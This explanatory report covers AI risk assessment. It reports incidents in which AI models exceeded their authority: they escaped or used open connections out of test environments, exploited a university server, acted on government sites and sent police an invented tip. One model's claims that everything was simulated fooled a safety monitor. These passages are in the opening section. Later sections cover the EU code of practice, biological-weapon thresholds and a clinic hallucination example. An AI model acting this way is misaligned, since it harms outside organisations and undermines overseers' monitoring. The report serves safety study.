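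It is unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense "knew" that the internet was real. Using tools that try to read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found hints of doubts that the model had not written down, but it considers this evidence weak. An assessor can measure the model's tendency to carry on without settling what it believed.

### What Anthropic changed

#### Training

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find that leaving out some training tasks probably made it worse. These tasks were impossible to complete and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one.

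Anthropic now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on more tasks of this kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The released model scored 4. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Newer models also behaved better when Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation:

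| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment during ordinary programming work | 59% | 15% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both tests, but by its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the environment more often, in 70% of runs. These percentages don't measure how often the models misbehave in everyday use, because the program that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

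The newer models also showed less biased reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both had a median score of 1 on the scale where Mythos 5 scored 4.

Results from simulations are hard to interpret because a model may suspect that it is in one, and this suspicion could raise or lower the measured rate of harmful actions. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In the capture-the-flag simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that their surroundings were fake.

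#### Test infrastructure

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August, the company had added a program that watches for attempts to leave an environment and unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

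Anthropic also asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several new practices:

- Confirm before every test that the environment is sealed.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.
- State which systems are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
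- Monitor the model while it works, and stop any run that goes out of scope.

The monitor also needs testing, because the model's propensity can make it less effective. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

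Sealing environments also doesn't help with tests that are supposed to use the internet. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model found a flaw in a university's public analysis tool and used it to run commands on the university's server. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic called the practical effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When Anthropic tried its new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped all of them. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this shows only that the fix works on cases the company already knew about.

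#### Permission and notification

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are a form of permission, because they set conditions on who may run its unreleased models without safeguards. It is less clear that notification has improved, because the practices in the August document cover isolation, scope and monitoring, but not how soon a tester must tell an outside organisation that a model has entered its systems.

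On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Better training might have prevented the tip, but shortening the delay would have required monitoring and a duty to report.

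### Two counterfactuals

To decide between the explanations, one can remove each suspected cause in turn and ask whether the harm would still have occurred.

| | Sealed environment | Environment connected to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Model that stops when its surroundings may be real | No harm | Probably no harm |
| Model that carries on regardless | No harm to outsiders, unless the model finds a way out | Harm to outsiders |

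Anthropic says a correct configuration would have prevented all four incidents. This seems right, because in each case the model used a connection that was already open.

A more careful model would probably have prevented at least the most serious incident. Anthropic replayed it with several models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But a model that is careful in one situation may not be in another. Opus 5 almost never declined when Anthropic put it in a different situation, at the point where the research model had begun to attack its target's neighbours. The replays also cover only a single step, and a model that declines once may still go ahead later.

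The harm required both a configuration that left a connection open and a model that would use it, so removing either one would have prevented it. It is therefore a mistake to ask which of the two was "the" cause, or to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

A working way to end the task would also probably have prevented both incidents, even with the same models and the same open connection. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but the command for doing so did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

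The two main remedies are still not interchangeable. A sealed environment protects outsiders from every model tested in it, and engineers can check the seal before a run. The seal fails if the model can break it, as OpenAI's models did in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A sealed environment also does not help when testers want the model online. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions without escaping. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

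Sealing the environment can also hide the propensity. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. If Irregular's environment had been sealed, no outsider would have suffered, but Anthropic might have learned of the problem much later and in a higher-stakes setting.

### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for engineers, because each party then fixes whatever it can, but it does not determine who should compensate the affected organisations.

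Outside commentators have described the incidents in different ways. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after the July disclosure, McKerchar treats them as a containment problem to which long-established security principles apply. McKerchar is right that containment is the quickest way to protect outsiders, but the article predates the evidence that Mythos 5 often carried on even when it wrote that its target might be real.

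METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, focuses more on the model. It wants independent investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to records and staff, for an initial eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

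Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint. That is too strong as a general rule, because prosecutors in many countries have discretion and hacking offences usually require intent. But it does point to a gap between how people and AI agents are treated, since a person who did what Opus 4.7 did could expect a police investigation.

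The most consequential dispute is in the European Union. The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission itself has said only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists propensities as a source of risk.

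Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, so models still in testing are exempt. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

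Both sides' positions have problems. If the exemption covers everything that happens in testing, the Act doesn't cover models while developers are deliberately running them without safeguards. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, a developer's duties begin only after a test has gone wrong, which is too late for a risk assessment to be useful.

The choice of description also affects the legal argument. Describing the incidents as the result of a broken test environment favours the exemption, because the environment existed only for research. Describing them as the result of the models' propensities favours the Commission, at least for models that Anthropic went on to sell, because a tendency found in testing may remain after release. If the outcome depends instead on who was harmed, the Commission needs to know whether any of the victims were in the EU. Bloomberg reports that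 the Commission has asked both companies, but outsiders cannot check this for Anthropic, which has not named the organisations its models entered.

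## The EU code for general-purpose models: risks that come from ability

Under the EU code of practice that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, developers must consider the harm a model could cause by being good at something. Unlike the sepsis alarm and the furniture shop's assistant, which can harm people by making mistakes, a model that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous because its explanation is correct.

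### Risk and systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines risk much as Guide 51 does, by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. A systemic risk has to meet three further conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
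- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

The furniture shop's invented return periods would probably not qualify, even if thousands of shops had the same problem, because weaker models invent answers too. Help with designing a weapon could qualify if only the most capable models could give it. Since the definition compares each model with the best ones, an ability could in principle stop meeting it as the field advances, even if the ability remained just as dangerous.

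The July 2025 code of practice has three chapters, and only the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties related to systemic risk, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

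The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that offers one way to comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet its duties under the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale in the EU and imposing fines, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission had not begun its planned proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI by early December.

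The code is also relevant to the dispute about testing. Article 3 of the AI Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, but the code's signatories recognise that they should also manage systemic risks during development.

### The steps of an assessment

A signatory has to complete a full assessment before it releases a model, and again if something undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

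1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and works out which are systemic. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. **Build scenarios.** For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could come about. It chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.
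3. **Estimate likelihood and severity.** The developer tests the model, gathers other evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, and models the path from scenario to harm. The resulting estimate can be a range of probabilities or just a label such as "moderate".
4. **Set tiers.** The developer defines measurable levels of risk in terms of what the model can do. At least one must be a level that the model has not reached.
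5. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer applies the tiers with a safety margin, which allows for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its abilities and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

These steps are connected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that scenario modelling should influence which tests a developer runs. The tiers matter mainly because the developer sets them in advance. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies have to decide beforehand which abilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around launch.

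In the first step, the developer also considers where each risk could come from. The code sorts these sources into three groups.

| Group | Some of the code's entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14 entries) | "offensive cyber capabilities"; "capabilities to evade human oversight"; "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive"; "capabilities to control physical systems" |
| Propensities (10 entries) | "misalignment with human intent"; "lack of performance reliability"; "discriminatory bias"; a tendency to "hallucinate"; "lawlessness" |
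| Affordances and other sources (13 entries) | "access to tools"; "level of human oversight"; "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails"; "inappropriate use of the model" |

An affordance is, roughly, what a model's configuration or surroundings allow it to do. The third group therefore covers much of what belongs to the system rather than the model. The code has no separate heading for limitations. It lists hallucination and unreliability under propensities, although a model that can't multiply reliably lacks an ability and has no inclination to make errors. Assessors who move findings from a list of limitations into an assessment under the code will have to relabel some of them.

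### When the model is working well

Suppose someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon and receives a correct answer. The model did what its user asked, so the chain from limitation to harm has no limitation at its start. A more capable model would have given a more dangerous answer.

An assessor could still find a failure in a safeguard. If the developer had installed a filter to block such requests and it didn't block them, that is a failure mode of the filter. But the hazard would exist even if nobody had built a filter.

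*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to include such hazards. Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They break a possible disaster into a sequence of events and estimate how likely each one is. The AI version starts from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of particular fields, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. This includes examining how competence and incompetence each create distinct hazards, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

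The examples in this table are invented.

| Aspect | Hazard from incompetence | Hazard from competence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of chemistry | The model tells a cleaner that two products are safe to mix when they are not | The model correctly explains how to make a poison |
| Finding flaws in software | The model misses a flaw in the furniture shop's website | The model finds the flaw for a thief |
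| Working alone for hours | The model loses track of its task and deletes files | The model completes a long attack without help |

Making the model better can reduce the hazards in the middle column but may increase those in the last column. Removing the ability altogether would harm legitimate users, a concern reflected in the code's reference to reducing biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Developers often keep the ability and control who can use it. Anthropic acknowledges on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity are advanced enough for people to misuse them.

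### One capability, step by step

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it explained its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

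*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main results. Participants used the model in two exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements, presumably as harmless substitutes for work on weapons. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished the first exercise within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

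But no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work that had little relevance.

The model's limitations therefore made it safer. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reached a similar conclusion about the previous version. Anthropic's finding depended mostly on the models' failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic has good reason to correct these weaknesses, since they also make the models less useful to honest biologists, but each correction would probably bring a model closer to CB-2.

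The thresholds come from Anthropic's own policy, so the table below is one way of matching them to the code, not Anthropic's submission to the EU.

| Step | For biological weapons | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | CBRN weapons are on the code's compulsory list | A rule |
| Build scenarios | A novice makes a known weapon; a well-funded team designs a new one without the rare expert it would otherwise need | Judgement about who might try and what holds them back |
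| Test the model | Two exercises, with grades and time estimates | Measurement, though much of what was measured is people's opinion |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | How many groups would try, how many would succeed and how many people would die | Mostly judgement, because tests of the model answer only part of this |
| Set tiers | CB-1 and CB-2 | Judgement, made in advance |
| Decide | CB-2 not reached; release with safeguards | Judgement, informed by the tests |

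Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably has not crossed the threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that the tests would catch a sudden advance before it happened. The first point is serious because the code requires measurable tiers. Nobody can directly observe a model "replacing rare experts", so a developer has to say beforehand which test results would count. Otherwise it can dismiss each new score as slightly too low.

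In June 2026, Anthropic called its finding on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it was still somewhat uncertain about its judgment on Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 then performed modestly better than its predecessors.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic introduced measures against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had judged that only CB-1 applied, not CB-2. The post proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Outsiders could then check decisions about safeguards more easily, because they could see which obstacle had prompted each one.

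### Who is responsible inside the company

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles and suggests who should hold each.

| Role | Task | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watch over how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
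| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and monitor their work, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

This resembles the 2011 guidance for US banks, in which business units owned the risks they created and other staff challenged them. The head of product is a good risk owner because that person can delay a launch or pay for a better filter. But the same person may also want the launch to go ahead, so the code gives monitoring to someone else. Companies must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

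The code is less clear about who makes the final decision. It treats accepting risk as part of risk assessment, which the owners manage, so they presumably make the decision unless the company arranges otherwise. The executive who monitors them has no explicit power to stop a release. The developer must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

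The company must also send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within ten days of learning that the model was involved in a death.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers and regulators are wrong to treat safety as a property of the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks people into giving away passwords. A model that helps to write the email cannot tell whether it is for a fraudster or an honest marketer. The text may be harmless by itself, because the malicious part is a link or attachment that the model is not shown. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email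 filters. They think adversarial testing of models is useful mainly as an early warning.

Safety engineers have reasons to agree. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers who borrow the term but base their case largely on tests of a finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they passed flight tests.

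Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so comparing them is a real fixed-model test. Anyone can use Fable, but it blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research have to apply. Because the two products have the same ability but different safeguards and users, a single safety judgement can't cover both.

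One reply is that some dangers depend little on how a model is used. A complete and workable plan for a new biological weapon has very few innocent purposes, unlike a persuasive email. The possible harm is also too large for a developer to wait and see what customers do with the model. The developer can test whether the model is able to produce such a plan before any product exists.

The reply is strongest when the developer releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos 5.2, its filters and customer vetting would no longer constrain anyone with a copy, and the company could not recall the copies. A developer planning such a release should therefore assess the model as if it had no safeguards.

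The code reflects both views. It applies to models, not systems, but signatories recognise that they should consider the foreseeable software and systems around a model. Their safeguards must suit how they release the model and withstand attempts to remove them. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe.

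Narayanan and Kapoor are right about safety, but it is still useful to test models before their use is known. Such tests establish an ability. The risk also depends on what else is available, even for released weights. A model adds little danger if a better one is already free to download, and the code exempts such a model from its security requirements. The exemption is reasonable for theft, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download, but it does not mean that the weaker model is harmless.

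### From a threshold to a level of risk

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but the threshold does not measure the absolute level of risk. AI Frontiers criticizes the common practice on these grounds: companies compare test results with thresholds and estimate what a model can do instead of how much harm to expect. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that new safety practices for advanced AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may undermine it.

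Suppose that 20 groups try to make a known biological weapon in a given year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. With a certain model's help, a group's chance rises to 0.5%. The developer's safeguards deny that help to nine groups in ten. (All the figures are invented.)

| Situation | Expected successes a year if 20 groups try | If 200 groups try |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.02 | 0.2 |
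| Model without safeguards | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.028 | 0.28 |

The model has the same ability in the last two rows, so it would be on the same side of any capability threshold. Yet the expected number of successes ranges from 0.028 to 1.0, a factor of about 36. The severity of an attack would widen the range.

The code only partly closes this gap. Developers must estimate probability and severity, but they define their tiers by capability and may leave the risk estimate out of those tiers. They must also use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but the code explains that phrase only in general terms. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods qualify.

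They compare two proposals. The first is to estimate risk from scenarios, much as in the table, by describing the path from hazard to harm, putting a likelihood on each step, and combining the likelihoods. Engineers used this approach for nuclear reactors in a well-known 1975 study. They could describe in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

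The second proposal sets thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This dependence matters in the example, because the two groups that get past the safeguards are probably the most skilled. If each of them had a 2% chance of success with the model's help, instead of 0.5%, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.028 to 0.058. A calculation that used the average chance for every group would miss this increase. Assessors can also update the network with new evidence, such as a test in which experts defeat the safeguards. But experts have to supply many of the probabilities, and it is hard to get reliable figures from them.

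Both proposals could make guesses look precise. Nobody knows how many groups would try to make a weapon in a given year, and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, with a written record of the assumptions behind each one. For now, a threshold is easier to apply and perhaps harder to manipulate than a long chain of estimates, provided the developer has said which results would cross it. But even a rough model can estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, which a threshold can't do. In the example, halving the number of groups that get past the safeguards would lower the expected number of successes from 0.028 to 0.024, so the developer could judge whether a better filter was worth building.

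## A worked example: from a model's error rate to a risk register and a design choice

The effect of a safeguard is easier to estimate for an ordinary product than for a biological weapon, because the product fails often enough for people to count the failures. Suppose a group of clinics uses a language model to turn clinicians' appointment notes into letters to patients and their family doctors, and a member of staff reviews each letter before it goes out. The clinics, the model and all the figures are invented, but real models share this one's main weakness, which is that it sometimes states something that is not in the notes, such as a dose that nobody prescribed.

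### What a published hallucination rate counts

The clinics might start by looking up a "hallucination rate" for their model. One well-known source is AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as health, law and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and a reply in which the model says it is not certain counts as not attempted.

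The hallucination rate is then:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers because the rate is meant to show what a model does when it cannot produce the right answer. Jackson and colleagues wanted to discourage guessing. Most tests count only correct answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by saying it does not know.

In late 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm also publishes accuracy (the share of all questions a model answers correctly) and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect). Any two of these three figures give the third, as well as the share of all questions the model answers incorrectly. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated this way.

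| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49%* |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 88% | 41%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 69%* | 22%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59%* | 11% | 5%* |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's, yet it gave fewer false answers. It guessed slightly more often when it lacked the correct answer, but this happened on fewer questions. The 2025 and 2026 rows are not comparable because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

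A low rate can also come from a model that knows little but seldom guesses. Artificial Analysis reported that a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate earlier in 2026, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was no higher than 46, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. However, guessing less often does not always reduce accuracy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

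The clinics can't tell from any of these figures how many of their letters will contain an invented statement. AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions that a model has to answer from memory, whereas the letter-writing model has the notes in front of it. Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey run a test of legal work that is a closer match. It checks each finished document against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, however good the rest of the work is.

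The clinics have to make a similar comparison themselves. They check 2,000 drafts against the notes and find 20 (1%) with an invented statement. With a sample this size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

### From 500 invented statements to 30

The clinics send 50,000 letters a year, so they expect about 500 to contain an invented statement. In most of these the statement is harmless, such as a remark that the patient arrived on time, but in one in five, or about 100 letters, it matters clinically. Reviewers miss 30% of those, so about 30 a year reach patients' records.

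The clinics consider either adding a second check that catches half of what the first reviewer misses or using the assistant only for administrative letters, such as appointment reminders, where just 2% of invented statements matter. Each column in the table assumes 50,000 letters so that the columns can be compared.

| | Original review | With a second check | Administrative letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
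| Letters with an invented statement (1%) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Invented statements that matter clinically | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Missed by the first reviewer (30%) | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Missed by the second check (50%) | – | 15 | – |
| Reach patients' records | 30 | 15 | 3 |

The model's error rate is 1% in every column. By the fixed-model test, that 1% is the limitation, and the differences in the bottom row come from the system and its use. If the clinics improved only the model, it would have to invent half as often to match the effect of the second check, and a tenth as often to match the effect of the restriction.

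Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that a company that assesses a model's weaknesses separately from its use can keep those findings when the use changes and reassess only the rest. The clinics should still check that the 1% holds for administrative letters, because these are based on different notes.

Suppose that only 20,000 of the 50,000 letters are administrative. These account for 1.2 of the 30 important errors, and the 30,000 clinical letters account for the other 28.8. Restricting the assistant to administrative letters would prevent most of its important errors, but staff would then have to write the clinical letters themselves, and they make mistakes too.

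A second check on the clinical letters alone would cut the total from 30 to 15.6, almost as much as checking everything would. At two minutes per check, it would take 1,000 hours of work a year, compared with 1,667 for checking everything. The restriction would be safer than this only if staff, writing unaided, made fewer than one important error in about 2,000 letters. That rate matters more to the decision than any benchmark score, and the clinics can estimate it from old letters.

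### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

The second check catches an extra 15 errors a year only if it catches half of the errors that the first reviewer misses. If the second reviewer, working alone, catches 50 of the 100 important errors, the benefit depends on how many of those 50 the first reviewer misses.

| How the reviewers' misses overlap | Caught among the first reviewer's 30 misses | Reach patients' records |
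|---|---|---|
| The second reviewer does as well on these 30 as on the rest | 15 | 15 |
| The second reviewer finds these 30 harder than the rest | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| The second reviewer misses every error that the first missed | 0 | 30 |

In the last row, the clinics pay for the second check and gain nothing from it. The first reviewer catches 70% and the second 50% in every row, so by the single-component test this failure belongs to the combination.

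The two reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors. An invented dose that happens to be the usual one looks right to anyone who reads only the letter, so a second reviewer who reads only the letter will probably accept it too. The clinics can measure this overlap by planting 200 important errors in test letters. If the first reviewer misses 60 of them, the clinics would count how many of those 60 the second reviewer finds.

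The best remedy is to give the second reviewer a different job. Khlaaf distinguishes a system requirement, which states what the system is for, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may do while doing it. For example, a self-driving car has to move into the right lane before a turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply. For the clinics, the system requirement might be that a letter reports what the clinician decided. A safety requirement might be that no letter goes out with a drug, dose or allergy that is missing from the patient's record. The second reviewer can check this by comparing the letter with the record item by item, without judging whether the letter reads well.

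A second check can also make the first reviewers less watchful, as a sepsis alarm can with clinicians. If the reviewers missed 60% of the important errors instead of 30%, the number of these errors reaching records would be back to 30.

### Sorting a muddled list

Before the clinics decide anything, their project team holds a meeting and writes down six "risks":

1. The AI hallucinates.
2. Wrong doses in letters.
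3. Letters go to old addresses.
4. The second reviewer misses what the first one missed.
5. Patients may come to harm.
6. The supplier may change the model.

| Finding | What a test or definition shows | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hallucination | The rate stays at 1% when the clinics change which letters the model drafts (fixed-model test) | Limitation |
| 2. Wrong doses | The entry needs a trigger and an effect: when the notes name a drug without a dose, the assistant supplies one and the reviewer approves it | Failure mode |
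| 3. Old addresses | Every part works as specified, because the specification takes the address from the original referral (fault-free test) | Failure mode caused by the specification |
| 4. Shared misses | Each reviewer performs acceptably alone (single-component test) | Failure mode of the safeguards |
| 5. Harm to patients | The entry has no likelihood, severity or stated use | Risk, not yet assessed |
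| 6. Model changes | Nobody has the authority to delay an update or the money to test it (owner test) | Risk, not yet managed |

The first and third findings both concern wrong information in a letter, but the repair test separates them. The clinics can fix most of the address errors by taking addresses from the current patient record. For now, they can only contain the model's tendency to invent information, though their supplier may reduce it with further training.

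Findings 1, 2, 4 and 5 are steps in one sequence. The model generates a made-up dose, the dose appears in the letter, both reviewers miss it, and a patient takes the wrong amount. A team that scored these four findings separately would count the same harm several times and might still not notice that one safeguard could interrupt the sequence. Findings 3 and 6 need their own entries.

### The finished register

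A risk register records an organisation's risks and what the organisation is doing about them. The clinics' register has three entries, with a separate line for each kind of information.

| | Invented clinical statements | Old addresses | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limitation** | In about 1% of drafts, the model states something that is not in the notes | None in the model | The 1% applies only to the version that the clinics tested |
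| **Failure mode** | When the notes name a drug without a dose, the assistant supplies one, and the letter goes out with it | When a patient has moved since the referral, the letter goes to the old address | When the supplier replaces the model, the assistant invents more often and nobody notices |
| **Likelihood** | About 30 important errors a year reach records with the original review | About 250 letters a year | Two updates a year; the chance that one is worse is unknown |
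| **Severity** | From a wasted appointment to death from a wrong dose | Loss of privacy or a missed appointment | The same as for invented statements, but in more letters |
| **Safeguard** | First review, plus a check of clinical letters against the record | Take the address from the current record | Notice of every update, and a new test on 2,000 letters before it goes live |
| **Residual risk** | About 16 important errors a year, if the two reviewers' misses are independent | About 50 letters a year, where the record is also out of date | A rise in the error rate that is too small for the test to detect |
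| **Owner** | Medical director | Head of patient administration | Chief information officer |

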